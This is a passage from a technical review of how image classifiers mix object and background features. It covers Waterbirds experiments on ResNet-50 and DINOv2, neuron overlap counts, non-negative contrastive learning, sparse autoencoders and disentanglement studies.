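| Cat | −1.1 | −1.7 | −2.5 | +8.4 | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Aeroplane | +8.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −19.9 | −26.9 | −0.2 |
| Potted plant | +2.2 | −6.5 | −16.5 | +2.0 | −10.7 | +2.4 |

Birds were easier to detect in forests and harder to detect indoors, while the reverse was true of cats, which fits where people usually photograph them. Another kind of detector, made by averaging detectors that were each trained on one image, gained 21.8% for birds in forests. But not every change is a learned association. Machinery made most objects harder to detect, perhaps because it is visually cluttered, and gardens contain other plants that a detector could mistake for potted ones. Schwalbe and colleagues also warn about animals on roads, but the effect there was small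 for birds and red foxes (−0.9% for foxes).

A "bird" direction from such a detector may therefore already contain some forest or water. If a researcher uses it to test whether a network represents birds and backgrounds separately, any mixing that shows up may come from the detector's training images rather than the network. Schwalbe and colleagues suggest training the detectors on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Training this way changed the directions considerably and made the detectors more robust, and one new background per image was enough for useful results. If a detector still does worse on some backgrounds after this training, the network is the more likely cause.

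## Do object and background share neurons?

The first view predicts that the neurons that detect a bird also respond to the water behind it, and the second predicts that bird and water are separable in the final layer. Both can be true, because bird and water can be separable in a layer even if every neuron responds to both. Tests on DINOv2, a vision transformer, found something close to this. In pretrained convolutional networks, partly different neurons represent the bird and the background. The clearest evidence of sharing comes from a smaller network trained from random weights on artificial images.

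### Counting the neurons a classifier uses

Qiu and colleagues had found that their small networks for artificial data split into core and background neurons, and they looked for the same split in a fine-tuned ResNet-50. They froze the network and fitted two new final layers to balanced data, one to predict the object and one to predict the spurious feature. They counted a neuron as core if its weight in the object layer was above a threshold, and as spurious if its weight in the spurious-feature layer was. In the Domino dataset, the spurious feature is a second picture that is joined to each photograph and correlates with the label. In CelebA, it is the person's gender.

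| Dataset | Core neurons | Spurious neurons | In both | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 | 4.7 |
| Domino | 86 | 81 | 5 | 3.4 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 | 9.7 |

Qiu and colleagues concluded that the network contains two nearly separate subnetworks. But two small sets of neurons chosen at random from a large layer would rarely share many neurons either. The last column gives the overlap expected if each set were a random draw from the layer's 2,048 neurons. For Waterbirds, this is 135 × 72 / 2,048 = 4.7. The observed overlaps are slightly larger than those expected by chance, so the counts don't suggest that training keeps the two features apart.

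They also set the weights of the shared neurons to zero. When we convert their correlation scores into accuracies on balanced data, accuracy on Waterbirds falls from 91.7% to about 89% for the bird and from 91.3% to 90.8% for the background. On Domino, it falls by 0.2 points for the object and stays at 100% for the spurious feature. On CelebA, it falls by 1.1 points for hair colour and 1.8 for gender. Recognising the object and recognising the spurious feature therefore both depend little on the shared neurons. However, the six shared neurons on Waterbirds are only 4% of the core neurons, and removing any other six might have lowered accuracy just as little.

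These counts cover the neurons that a classifier uses, which can differ from the neurons that respond to a feature. Suppose a layer has two neurons, where the first outputs B + 0.5W and the second outputs W, with B standing for the bird and W for the background, as before. A final layer can predict the bird from the first neuron alone, because B always determines that neuron's sign, and can predict the background from the second. The count of shared neurons is then zero, although the first neuron responds to both features. A more exact final layer would subtract half of the second neuron's output from the first's to recover B. The count would then be one, but the shared neuron would be the second, which responds only to the background.

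The two new layers also leave out most of the neurons that the original classifier used. On Waterbirds, the original final layer gave 1,622 neurons a weight above the threshold, but only 201 appear in either of the new sets. The other 1,400 or so could respond to birds, water or both.

### Swapping half of the picture

Chew and Wang measured responses instead, in the experiment described earlier on Domino images with handwritten digits. They calculated the photograph's share of the effect both for the final classifier and for each of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18. A share of 100% means that a neuron responds only to the photograph, and 50% means that it responds equally to the photograph and the digit.

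After training with the correlation, the neurons' shares were around 50%, but at single positions in the image, before average pooling, they were often close to 0% or 100%.

When the digit did not correlate with the label in training, the shares were close to 100% throughout the network. In this network, neurons became mixed only when the digit helped predict the label. This counts against feature contamination as the cause of the mixing, since contamination should make neurons respond to the digit even when it is unrelated to the label. However, a handwritten digit in its own half of the image may be unusually easy to ignore, so the result may not extend to natural backgrounds, such as a lake behind a duck.

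Chew and Wang thus reached the opposite conclusion from Qiu and colleagues about similar images. The ResNet-18 had no pretraining and had to distinguish ten classes with a quarter as many neurons as the other network. Superposition would predict more sharing under those conditions. But the different definitions could explain the disagreement on their own, because a final layer can use a neuron for the photograph even if the neuron also responds to the digit.

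### Sorting neurons by what they respond to

In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023), Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues tested whether removing background neurons makes a classifier more robust. They used three pretrained networks without fine-tuning them on Waterbirds. Two were convolutional, a ResNet-50 with 2,048 neurons in its last hidden layer and a RegNetY with 7,392. The third, DINOv2, has fewer than 800.

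For every training image, they used an automatic tool to outline the bird. They then used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributes to a neuron's activity by adding up the neuron's sensitivity to that pixel as a blank image gradually turns into the real one. Each neuron received the score

score = (average contribution of a bird pixel) − (average contribution of a background pixel),

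where contributions count by size, regardless of sign. The final score is the average over all training images. Darbinyan and colleagues call it "spuriousness", but a high score means that the neuron responds mainly to the bird. They kept the neurons with the highest scores and trained a linear classifier on them with the usual skewed data.

A classifier might improve simply because it has fewer inputs and is therefore less able to fit chance patterns. To test this, the researchers applied a random rotation, which replaces each neuron with a random mixture of all of them. The rotation preserves all the information in the layer, but if the original neurons were fairly pure, the mixtures are not. The researchers scored the mixtures the same way and trained classifiers on the best ones.

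The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. The number in brackets is how many neurons or mixtures were kept. The text below explains the last three rows.

| Input to the linear classifier | ResNet-50 | RegNetY | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 60.2 | 83.5 | 88.5 |
| Neurons with the highest bird scores | 67.7 (100) | 88.0 (350) | 79.8 (100), 88.6 (700) |
| Best mixtures after random rotation | 55.8 (300) | 85.6 (350) | 76.6 (100), 89.2 (700) |
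| Label part of an autoencoder | 78.7 | 87.4 | 93.5 |
| Label part, 20 principal components | 81.7 | 90.4 | 94.0 |
| All neurons, balanced training data | 82.9 | 94.1 | 94.6 |

In ResNet-50, keeping only the 100 best neurons raised worst-group accuracy by 7.5 points, and keeping up to about 260 still helped. Rotated mixtures of the neurons did clearly worse than the original neurons when up to 250 were kept. Different neurons must therefore partly encode the bird and the background.

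The evidence for RegNetY is weaker. Selecting neurons gained 4.5 points, but selecting mixtures gained 2.1, so nearly half of the improvement may come from having fewer inputs. The results also varied by one to two points when Darbinyan and colleagues resampled the training images. They found a clear advantage over the mixtures only when using 150 neurons or fewer.

### Looking for directions instead of neurons

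Selecting neurons recovered only about a third of the gap between the ordinary classifier for ResNet-50 and the one trained on balanced data. Darbinyan and colleagues suspected that the rest of the mixing was linear, as in the earlier toy example of two neurons that carry B + 1.5W and B − 1.5W. They therefore trained a linear autoencoder to rewrite the layer's activity in three parts. One part should predict the label, one should predict the background, and the third should hold whatever else is needed to reconstruct the original activity. Training minimised

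label error + background error + 10 × reconstruction error + 50 × dependence,

where the last term measures how strongly the label part and the background part depend on each other statistically. In the original training data, accurate readings of bird and background could not be independent, because the two are correlated. Darbinyan and colleagues therefore repeated images from the smaller groups until all four groups were equally large. The autoencoder needs to know each image's group, but not the outline of the bird.

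With ResNet-50, a classifier given only the label part reached 78.7% on the worst group. Reducing this part to its top 20 principal components, the directions along which it varies most, raised this to 81.7%. The encoder had presumably shrunk the directions that carry the background, so most of the remaining variation came from the bird. The top 20 principal components of the original neurons gave only 51.3%, so the background evidently accounts for much of the variation there.

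Separating features explains only part of the autoencoder's success. It also learned from group labels and balanced data, which also make last-layer retraining work. For ResNet-50, even a classifier that received all three parts did about six points better than one that received the original neurons, although a perfect linear rewriting should make no difference. Darbinyan and colleagues suspect that the encoder happened to lose some information about the background.

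Darbinyan and colleagues call the last row of the table an upper bound. They obtained it by training classifiers on parts of the test set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. It isn't a real limit on what the features allow, since Izmailov and colleagues got 88.2% from a frozen ResNet-50 with balanced data, compared with 82.9% here. Izmailov and colleagues used a different fitting procedure, while Darbinyan and colleagues had switched off any penalty on large weights. The row still shows that a weighted sum of the original neurons can make much better use of the bird than the one ordinary training produces.

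### Why dropping neurons fails in DINOv2

In DINOv2, keeping the 100 neurons with the highest bird scores lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.5% to 79.8%, but 20 principal components of the label part were enough to reach 94.0%. The information about the bird therefore fits into a few directions that each combine many neurons. The neurons' scores also varied less than in ResNet-50, and selecting neurons worked little better than selecting random mixtures of neurons. Darbinyan and colleagues infer that most neurons in DINOv2 are neither purely bird nor purely background.

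The architecture probably contributes to this. In ResNet-50, a ReLU acts on each neuron separately just before average pooling, so the output depends on which features share a neuron. A vision transformer's output is a sum of contributions from successive blocks, without a ReLU at the end, so its features are less likely to line up with single neurons. But DINOv2 also learned from different images and without labels, so comparing these three networks cannot isolate the effect of the architecture.

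A vision transformer also moves information between patches, which makes it harder to tell object from background by position. Kumar and Jain (2026), in *Object Context Leaves a Halo*, encoded the same patches twice with DINOv2, once within the whole photograph and once within a crop. Each patch's pixels stayed the same, so any change in its output had to come from the missing surroundings or from its new position in the grid. Across 900 photographs, background patches near an object changed 32–67% more than distant ones in the middle blocks, depending on the version of DINOv2. In the last block, this difference mostly shrank or reversed.

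Much of the effect came from position, since objects tend to be near the centre of a photograph. When Kumar and Jain compared near and distant background at the same image position in block 5, the excess disappeared in the two standard versions of DINOv2. It remained in two versions with registers, which are extra slots where the network can store information about the whole image. In those versions, background near an object changed 8% and 20% more than distant background. These figures could be overestimates, because some of the nearby patches may have contained a few pixels of the object. The experiment measures how much patches depend on their surroundings, not how many neurons object and background share, and this dependence can differ between layers of one network and between versions of one model.

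*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) gives another reason not to infer what a unit represents from where it activates. It analyzed DINOv2 with a sparse autoencoder of 32,000 units and found that classification relies on "Elsewhere" units, which carry information about the object but are active everywhere except on it. *DiG-IN* (2023) classifies neurons by the share of their activation map that lies outside the object. This method separated four core neurons from four spurious ones, but it would classify an "Elsewhere" unit as background.

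### Neurons for the exceptions

In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), You, Dai and colleagues looked for a different kind of neuron. They suspected that networks memorise the few birds on the wrong background instead of learning to recognise them. In a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Waterbirds, they selected the neurons with the largest weights anywhere in the network, or those whose weights most influenced the loss for a particular group, and set the top one, two or three to zero. Accuracy on the training images changed by up to 12.0 points for birds on the wrong background, but by no more than 2.2 points for the others. The table shows the size of the change, in percentage points, after they zeroed the three neurons with the largest weights.

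| Group | Original training accuracy | Change in training accuracy | Original test accuracy | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 97.3 | 0.9 | 97.0 | 1.8 |
| Landbird on water | 47.8 | 1.6 | 35.7 | 2.2 |
| Waterbird on land | 69.6 | 10.7 | 57.0 | 0.3 |
| Waterbird on water | 97.6 | 0.3 | 96.3 | 0.2 |

For waterbirds on land, training accuracy changed considerably but test accuracy hardly changed, as we would expect if these neurons help the network remember particular training images. A neuron that carried the water feature should also affect how the network classifies new images, so these are not "background neurons" in the sense of the earlier experiments.

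This result is based on few images. The training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, so 10.7 points is six images. The largest change, 12.0 points for landbirds on water, is 22 of 184 images. The network was also much less accurate on these two groups to begin with, so more of their images probably lay close to the boundary between the labels, where any disturbance can change the answer. Removing randomly chosen neurons would show how much of the effect is due to this closeness to the boundary.

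Memorisation also cannot explain most of the poor performance. Accuracy was 12 to 13 points higher in training than in testing for both groups, but the network misclassified more than half of the landbirds on water in training, so it had not memorised those images.

You et al. then tried to counteract memorisation. They repeatedly copied the network without the top 0.01% of its neurons, and trained the full network to produce outputs similar to the copy's. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 64.0% to 80.9% for ResNet-50 and from 52.7% to 76.5% for a small vision transformer. But ResNet-50 still reached 73.8% when the copy lacked 10% of its neurons, so the improvement does not seem to depend on a few particular neurons. The procedure also replaced the standard cross-entropy loss with squared error. With cross-entropy, ResNet-50 reached only 71.3%.

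### Following a neuron through a shift

A distribution shift can reveal what a neuron responds to by separating features that always occurred together in training. In *Deephys*, Sarkar, Groth and colleagues (2023) trained a network on handwritten digits in which each digit had its own colour, then swapped the colours. Before the swap, two neurons both responded to pink fives, and it was impossible to distinguish them using images from the training distribution. After the swap, one still responded to fives, while the other responded to whichever digit was now pink.

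Sarkar and colleagues also compared each neuron's strongest responses before and after the exchange. The neuron that followed colour kept 83.5% of its original strength, and the one that followed shape kept 71.3%. The shape neuron may therefore have responded partly to colour, although they describe it as tuned to shape.

One neuron in an ImageNet network responded most strongly to birds and other animals in water. When sketches replaced the photographs, it still responded most to birds in water, but at 61.4% of its previous strength. The sketches changed the style of the images without separating the bird from the water, so it remains unclear whether the neuron detects the bird, the water or both. A useful test would show the same bird and the same water in separate images.

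### Which of the three cases is it?

The earlier toy example had three cases: separate neurons, mixed neurons that a final layer can still separate, and mixing that destroys information. ResNet-50 falls between the first two, since selecting neurons helped but finding new directions helped much more. DINOv2 is close to the second. In both models, a linear classifier can still recognise most birds on the wrong background despite the mixing inside single neurons.

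The third case would be the most serious for last-layer retraining, but there is little sign of it on Waterbirds when the network has been pretrained. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy almost to the accuracy on plain grey backgrounds, which would hardly be possible if real backgrounds had destroyed much information about the birds. Chew and Wang's network, which was not pretrained, could be an example of the second or third case, because it is unclear whether better final-layer weights existed than those retraining produced.

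To distinguish the cases, researchers need to vary object and background separately and record each neuron's activity over its full range. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) uses a selectivity index that does part of this without heatmaps:

selectivity = coverage × (average activity on the preferred class − average on the rest) / (sum of the two averages)

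Coverage measures how consistently the neuron is active on its preferred class. The same formula can measure selectivity for backgrounds. On a balanced set, the toy neuron ReLU(B + 1.5W) has an average activity of 1.25 on waterbirds and 0.25 on landbirds, and is active on half of the waterbirds. Its selectivity is 0.5 × 1/1.5 = 0.33 for birds and 1 for water. The index can therefore be used to identify a mixed neuron that would look clean from its strongest images alone.

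It does not show whether a final layer could undo the mixing. For that, we can split a neuron's activity into four terms:

activity = average + b × B + w × W + i × B × W

Here b is the effect of the bird, w is the effect of the background, and i is their interaction, which is how much the bird's effect depends on the background.

| Neuron | b | w | i |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B + 1.5W | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
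| ReLU(B + 1.5W) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| ReLU(B − 1.5W) | 0.5 | −0.75 | −0.5 |

In the first two neurons, object and background don't interact, so a final layer only needs to cancel the background term. The bird changes the third neuron's activation by 2 over water and not at all over land. The fourth neuron, which solved the problem in the earlier example, has a background effect and interaction opposite to the third's, so adding their activations cancels both. A decisive test therefore has to cover the whole layer.

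Researchers could use the bird outlines from which Waterbirds was made to place each bird on many backgrounds and on plain grey. They could show these images to current models such as SigLIP 2 and record the activity of several layers before and after fine-tuning, then train a classifier on a balanced set of these recordings and test it on new birds and backgrounds. If the first view is right, recognition should remain much worse on real backgrounds than on grey, even with a flexible classifier and plenty of data. If the second is right, a linear classifier should do almost equally well on both, no matter how many neurons respond to both bird and water.

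## Do less mixed features survive a shift better?

If mixing makes classifiers fail on new data, classifiers with less mixed features should lose less accuracy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report this result in *Beyond Interpretability*. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who studied feature contamination.) But their largest gains came with wrong training labels, and none of their tests put familiar objects on misleading backgrounds. The gains may also come from sparsity, meaning few units are active on each image, rather than from each unit representing one concept.

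### Two ways to get purer features

Zhang and colleagues started from SimCLR, a standard form of contrastive learning, which trains a network on images without labels. SimCLR makes two altered versions of each image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. Training pushes the network f to give these two versions, x and x⁺, similar outputs, and to give other images, x⁻, different ones. The loss for one pair is

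loss = −log [exp(f(x) · f(x⁺)) / (exp(f(x) · f(x⁺)) + average of exp(f(x) · f(x⁻)))]

This loss depends only on products between outputs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* that rotating all the outputs together leaves every product unchanged. Suppose the output is (1, 0) for cats and (0, 1) for cars, so each concept has its own unit. A rotation by 45 degrees turns these into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both units now respond to both concepts, but the loss is the same, so the loss does not favour pure units.

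Non-negative contrastive learning (NCL) uses the same loss but replaces f(x) with ReLU(f(x)). An output of −0.71 is then impossible, which rules out this rotation. The terms of the inner product between two images also cannot cancel, because none are negative, so two dissimilar images can have an inner product near zero only if they share few active units. With NCL, about 90% of the units were at zero on a typical image, while ordinary contrastive learning produced almost no zeros.

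The other way is to leave the trained network unchanged and add a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Zhang and colleagues used an SAE that keeps a fixed number of units active (256 of 2,048) and trained it to minimise ‖f(x) − f̂(x)‖², where f̂(x) is the reconstruction of f(x).

### Large gains with wrong labels, small ones on new images

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and froze it. They fitted a linear classifier to each kind of feature. In some tests they altered the test images. In others they replaced a share of the training labels with random wrong ones and tested on unaltered images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

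| Test | SimCLR | NCL | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 66.8 | 66.8 | 66.1 |
| Weak random noise in test images | 58.8 | 61.4 | 59.0 |
| Strong random noise in test images | 28.9 | 33.3 | 30.7 |
| Sketches | 23.5 | 25.2 | 24.4 |
| Images repainted in other styles | 16.5 | 18.7 | 17.2 |
| Other image corruptions | 31.7 | 33.6 | 32.5 |
| 10% of training labels wrong | 63.3 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
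| 60% of training labels wrong | 54.9 | 60.8 | 58.6 |
| 90% of training labels wrong | 34.4 | 48.1 | 45.9 |

Purer features brought no gain with correct labels and ordinary images. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures, NCL was 1.8 points worse than SimCLR when the labels were correct, but 9.6 points better when 90% of the labels were wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole network on labelled images. To keep the features purer, they put a ReLU in front of the final layer and trained with

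loss = −log [exp(ReLU(f(x)) · w_y) / Σ exp(ReLU(f(x)) · w_c)],

where w_y is the weight vector of the correct class and the sum runs over all classes c. With a tenth of the training images, this raised accuracy from 49.2% to 52.9%. With all of them, it raised accuracy from 75.6% to 76.1%. With 80% of the labels wrong, the gain was much larger, from 32.7% to 46.2%.

In the test with a tenth of the images, the ReLU lowered accuracy on the training images from 88.5% to 83.6% while raising it on new ones. This suggests that the purer features mainly reduce overfitting, in which a classifier learns accidental details of its training examples.

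### Wrong labels are not new backgrounds

When a classifier is trained with wrong labels, the test images still look like the training images, so there is no distribution shift in its inputs. Even when 90% of the labels are wrong, the correct label is still the most common one for each class. Out of 1,000 pictures of ducks, about 100 keep the label "duck", and the other 900 are spread over 99 labels, about nine each. A classifier that predicted the most common label for each class would be right, so the test measures how well a classifier ignores random errors.

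Unlike a random error, a spurious correlation is a consistent pattern in the data. If ducks almost always appear on water, a unit that responds to duck and water together predicts the label well, and it helps a classifier ignore wrong labels as well as a unit for ducks alone would. The two units differ only when a duck appears away from water.

The altered images are a distribution shift, but NCL's gains on them were small. SimCLR lost 43.3 points between ordinary images and sketches, and NCL recovered 1.7 of them. Across the sketches, repainted images and corruptions, NCL recovered only 4–5% of the loss. These shifts also do not test dependence on backgrounds. Noise degrades the duck and the pond alike, and a sketch may omit the pond but does not replace it with a forest.

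The theory behind NCL gives little reason to expect it to separate a duck from its pond. Wang and colleagues assume that each image belongs to one or a few hidden classes, and that its two altered versions come from the same hidden class. Under this assumption, the best solution has one unit per hidden class. But one crop of a photograph may show mostly duck, and another mostly water. Training pushes the network to treat both crops as the same thing, so the ideal "pure" unit may well respond to either.

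### Purity or sparsity?

Zhang and colleagues measured purity by semantic consistency, which is the share of the images activating a unit that belong to the most common class among them. On ImageNet-100, it averaged 1.0% for SimCLR, 12.3% for NCL and 7.2% for the SAE. Even with NCL, nearly 90% of the images that activate a typical unit come from classes other than its most common one.

A unit that is active on every image gets the lowest possible score, which is 1% with 100 equally common classes, even if its strongest responses are all to cats. The score therefore rises with sparsity as well as with purity. It also treats classes as concepts, so a unit that responds only to wheels is penalised because many kinds of vehicle have them.

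The score would not help much to find neurons that mix birds with backgrounds. In the Waterbirds training set, 1,241 images have a water background, and 1,057 of these show waterbirds, so a unit that responded only to water would score 85%. The mixed neuron ReLU(B + 1.5W) from the toy example would get the same score, because it is active on the same images.

In Zhang and colleagues' own checks, accuracy with 90% wrong labels rose as the SAE became sparser, from 38.9% with 1,024 active units to 43.1% with 512 and 45.9% with 64. With correct labels, it fell from 66.8% to 66.4% and then 64.2%. They did not report the purity of the units at each setting, so either sparsity or purity could explain the trend.

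Sparsity could help even if every unit responded to a random assortment of things. A wrong label on one image changes the classifier's weights only for the units active on that image. If each image activated a random 1,024 of 2,048 units, two images would share about 512 active units. If each activated only 256, they would share about 32, so a wrong label on one image would affect the other's score much less.

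Purity alone, by contrast, cannot help a linear classifier trained with plain gradient descent. If we rotate the features so that every unit becomes a mixture, we can rotate the classifier's weights in the same way and get the same scores. When training starts from zero weights, the weights follow this rotation at every step, so pure and mixed units give the same predictions, whether the labels are right or wrong. (This equivalence fails for training methods that adjust the step for each weight separately.) The benefit of NCL and the SAE must therefore come largely from something that a rotation does not undo, and the many zeros are an obvious candidate.

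The choice of layer also matters more than the choice of method. The classifiers in the table read the output of a small extra network that SimCLR attaches for pretraining and that researchers usually discard afterwards. On the layer before it, accuracy with 90% wrong labels was 9.7% for SimCLR and 9.8% for NCL. Zhang and colleagues reply that NCL makes only the output of the extra network non-negative, so the earlier layer is not guaranteed to be pure. This is a reasonable explanation for why NCL's gain disappears there. But moving from the earlier layer to the later one raised SimCLR's accuracy by almost 25 points, although the later layer has the lowest possible purity score, and switching from SimCLR to NCL on the later layer added about 14 more.

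One observation by Zhang and colleagues concerns purity more directly. They took a classifier trained on SimCLR features with 90% wrong labels and found the most active unit for each image. These units had higher semantic consistency for images the classifier got right than for those it got wrong. But some classes are easier to recognise, and an easy class may produce both consistent units and correct answers.

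They also tested the idea on language models by adding ReLUs to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that needs little compute. In one of two tests, the model's average score for unsafe answers fell from 7.90 to 3.53, and in the other it barely changed, from 6.12 to 6.04. They used sparsity as the measure of purity, so the results cannot distinguish the effect of purity from that of sparsity.

Two papers from 2026 suggest that purity, sparsity and accuracy do not always change together. *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* adds a gate to NCL that filters out features common to many images. It reports a 142.1% improvement in semantic consistency over earlier methods, but describes accuracy on later tasks only as "maintained".

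Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, trained vision transformers with a penalty that gives neighbouring neurons similar weights. SAEs fitted to these networks used 11% fewer active units per image patch, but single neurons became no more selective, with a purity score of 0.234 without the penalty and 0.236 with it. Accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6%. Across nine networks, accuracy accounted for 72% of the variation in the number of active units, so comparisons between networks of different sparsity may reflect differences in accuracy.

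Darbinyan and colleagues' results on Waterbirds show the opposite pattern from *Beyond Interpretability*. An ordinary linear classifier did far better on the worst group with DINOv2 than with a ResNet-50, even though the ResNet-50's neurons are purer. This shows that a network can handle new backgrounds fairly well without pure neurons, but not that mixing helps, because the two networks differ in many other respects.

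### Why the toy model does not settle it

Zhang and colleagues used a toy model of superposition to explain their results. Each input has 40 concepts of varying strength, and the label is the strongest one. The network must compress the input into 20 dimensions. A pure version keeps 20 concepts and drops the rest, while a mixed version stores more than 20 in overlapping directions. With clean data, the mixed version was more accurate, at 58% compared with 50%. The pure version was more accurate when 90% of the labels were wrong, at 31% compared with 26%, and when the inputs were noisy, at 19% compared with 16%.

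They then analysed a smaller case mathematically. There are two concepts, x₁ and x₂. Each is absent 20% of the time and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The label is 1 if x₁ is greater than x₂, and 0 otherwise. The layer has one dimension, which holds either the pure feature x₁ or the mixed feature x₁ − x₂. To compare the two, they used the score

J = (distance between the two classes' averages) / (σ₀ × σ₁),

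where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations within each class. A higher J is supposed to mean that the classes are easier to separate.

- **Pure feature:** 0.406 / (0.246 × 0.266) = 6.2
- **Mixed feature:** 0.748 / (0.276 × 0.266) = 10.2

The mixed feature has the higher J when the labels are correct, as in the larger model. Wrong labels put some members of each class into the other, which brings the class averages closer together and increases the spread within each class. The spread grows more for the mixed feature because its classes were further apart. When at least a quarter of the labels are wrong, the pure feature has the higher J.

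This reversal happens because J depends on a feature's scale. Doubling a feature doubles the distance but quadruples the product of the standard deviations, so J halves even though the classes are just as easy to separate. The mixed feature ranges from −1 to 1 and the pure one from 0 to 1, so the mixed feature's wider range lowers its J. Dividing the distance by the square root of σ₀ × σ₁ instead removes the effect of scale. The mixed feature then stays ahead at every rate of wrong labels below 50%, and the same correction reverses the paper's similar result for noisy inputs.

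Calculating accuracy directly leads to the same conclusion. The mixed feature is positive exactly when the label is 1, so a threshold at zero classifies every example correctly. Random errors in fewer than half of the labels do not move the best threshold, so with enough data a classifier will find it. The best threshold on the pure feature, 0.375, classifies only 77% of examples correctly. The simulation with 40 concepts reproduces the pattern seen in real networks, but the theorem does not explain it.

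### Older experiments on disentangled features

Earlier researchers studied a similar question about disentangled representations, in which each unit tracks one property of the image, such as shape, size or position. Most used variational autoencoders (VAEs), networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from that list.

*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) sets out why such a representation ought to cope with new combinations. Suppose the training images include hearts and large shapes, but no large hearts. A model that has learned shape and size jointly gives this combination a probability of about zero. A model that has learned them separately gives it

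probability of heart × probability of large,

which is above zero. The same reasoning would apply to a waterbird in a forest, since both the bird and the forest are familiar.

Experiments have supported this only in part. Montero and colleagues, in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021), left chosen combinations of properties out of the training images and tested VAEs on those combinations. Xu and colleagues ran a similar test but left combinations out at random. According to *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023), both found that more disentangled VAEs did no better, or even worse, on new combinations.

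Dittadi and colleagues reported a more favourable result in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (2021). They trained VAEs on simulated images of a robotic setup and tested them under new simulated conditions and on real photographs of the same setup. Networks with more disentangled features generally did better on the shifted data.

The study closest to the problem of birds and backgrounds is *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2021), by Träuble and colleagues. They trained more than 4,000 models on images in which some properties were correlated. The models learned the correlation, and their units mixed the correlated properties, but a small number of labels was enough to correct this afterwards. Without those labels, methods that aim for pure units may fail in the case that matters here, where bird and water nearly always occur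 together.

The disagreement continued in 2026, when *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* still called the relationship between disentanglement and generalization to new combinations of properties unclear. It cites a later result by Montero and colleagues, in which highly disentangled models failed when the properties interacted. Bird and background may also interact in a photograph, since reeds can hide a bird and water can reflect it.

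### Purer units, identical errors

The activities of DUNE's purer subunits add up to exactly the original neuron's activity for every possible image, including those from a shifted distribution. The network with purer units therefore labels every image the same way as the original network and makes the same errors. If the original gets 40% of waterbirds on land wrong, so does the purer version.

If the final layer reads the neurons directly, with no ReLU in between, we can remove the mixed neuron without changing any score. DUNE adds the subunits together again, which arguably keeps the mixed neuron, but we can instead connect each subunit to the final layer with the weight of its original neuron.

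The argument also works in reverse, because rotating the last hidden layer can mix every neuron without changing the network's answers, as long as the final weights rotate with it. Two networks can therefore have the same OOD accuracy however much their units differ in purity. This means polysemanticity in single units cannot by itself make a classifier fail, and removing it is not enough to fix the failure. Any gain has to come from a further step that changes what the network computes, such as retraining a layer on the purer units or switching some of them off.

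Such a step could make a difference for a neuron like ReLU(B + 1.5W), which outputs 0 for both kinds of bird on land. Suppose we could split its input into one subunit for B and another for 1.5W. If we add them before the ReLU, the neuron's output stays the same. If we switch off the water subunit, the neuron becomes ReLU(B), which is 1 for waterbirds and 0 for landbirds on any background. The split gives us access to information that the ReLU used to destroy. However, DUNE itself would probably leave this neuron whole, for the reason given earlier.

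The argument is compatible with much of the first view. Feature contamination is a claim about which weights a network learns, and a network that had never learned the background weights would compute a different function. Interference between overlapping directions and information lost at a ReLU can also cause errors. All of these can be true of a network whether or not its individual neurons are polysemantic. But the argument does show that we can't conclude that a network will fail on new backgrounds just because it has many polysemantic neurons.

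### An experiment that would separate the explanations

DUNE would also be useful in a controlled test of *Beyond Interpretability*, because DUNE's subunits are purer without being sparse. Bağcı and colleagues note that most of them are active at once, some with negative values. Adding a set of sparse but mixed features would give all four combinations of purity and sparsity from one frozen network.

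| | Mixed units | Purer units |
|---|---|---|
| **Many active at once** | Original neurons | DUNE subunits |
| **Few active at once** | Largest activities after a random rotation | Sparse autoencoder |

Researchers could fit a linear classifier to each of the four sets of features, once on the skewed Waterbirds training set and once on balanced data, and compare worst-group accuracy. The right-hand column should do better in both rows if purity helps, and the lower row should do better in both columns if sparsity helps. If the four differ on skewed data but not on balanced data, the form of the features affects how strongly a classifier picks up the correlation, but refitting the final layer on balanced data removes that effect.

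The experiment needs three controls for its result to be informative. The classifiers should have similar accuracy on familiar images, given what Ranka and colleagues found about sparsity and accuracy. Purity should be measured on images that vary bird and background separately. The comparison should also include a classifier fitted directly to the layer below. In DINOv2, DUNE builds its subunits from 3,072 inputs, while the layer it splits has only 768 neurons, so a classifier on the subunits could do better just because it has more information. If a classifier on the 3,072 inputs did equally well, purity would not explain the improvement.

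## Does removing background features work?

Removing background features can work very well on Waterbirds. Several methods raise worst-group accuracy above 90% and lower average accuracy by less than two points, if at all. Most of them retrain at least part of the network after weakening the link between background and label. Switching off background units in a trained network has helped much less. Tests on natural photographs are rarer, and they usually don't show how much of the gain comes from ignoring the background.

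### Limiting one part of the class score

SpuFix limits how much the 322 directions marked as spurious can contribute to a class score. It uses the components described earlier, which split the score into a constant and one term per direction. It needs no retraining or further labels, and it can be transferred to other ImageNet classifiers. Neuhaus and colleagues, who developed it, report that it consistently reduces dependence on the marked features, with a negligible effect on test accuracy.

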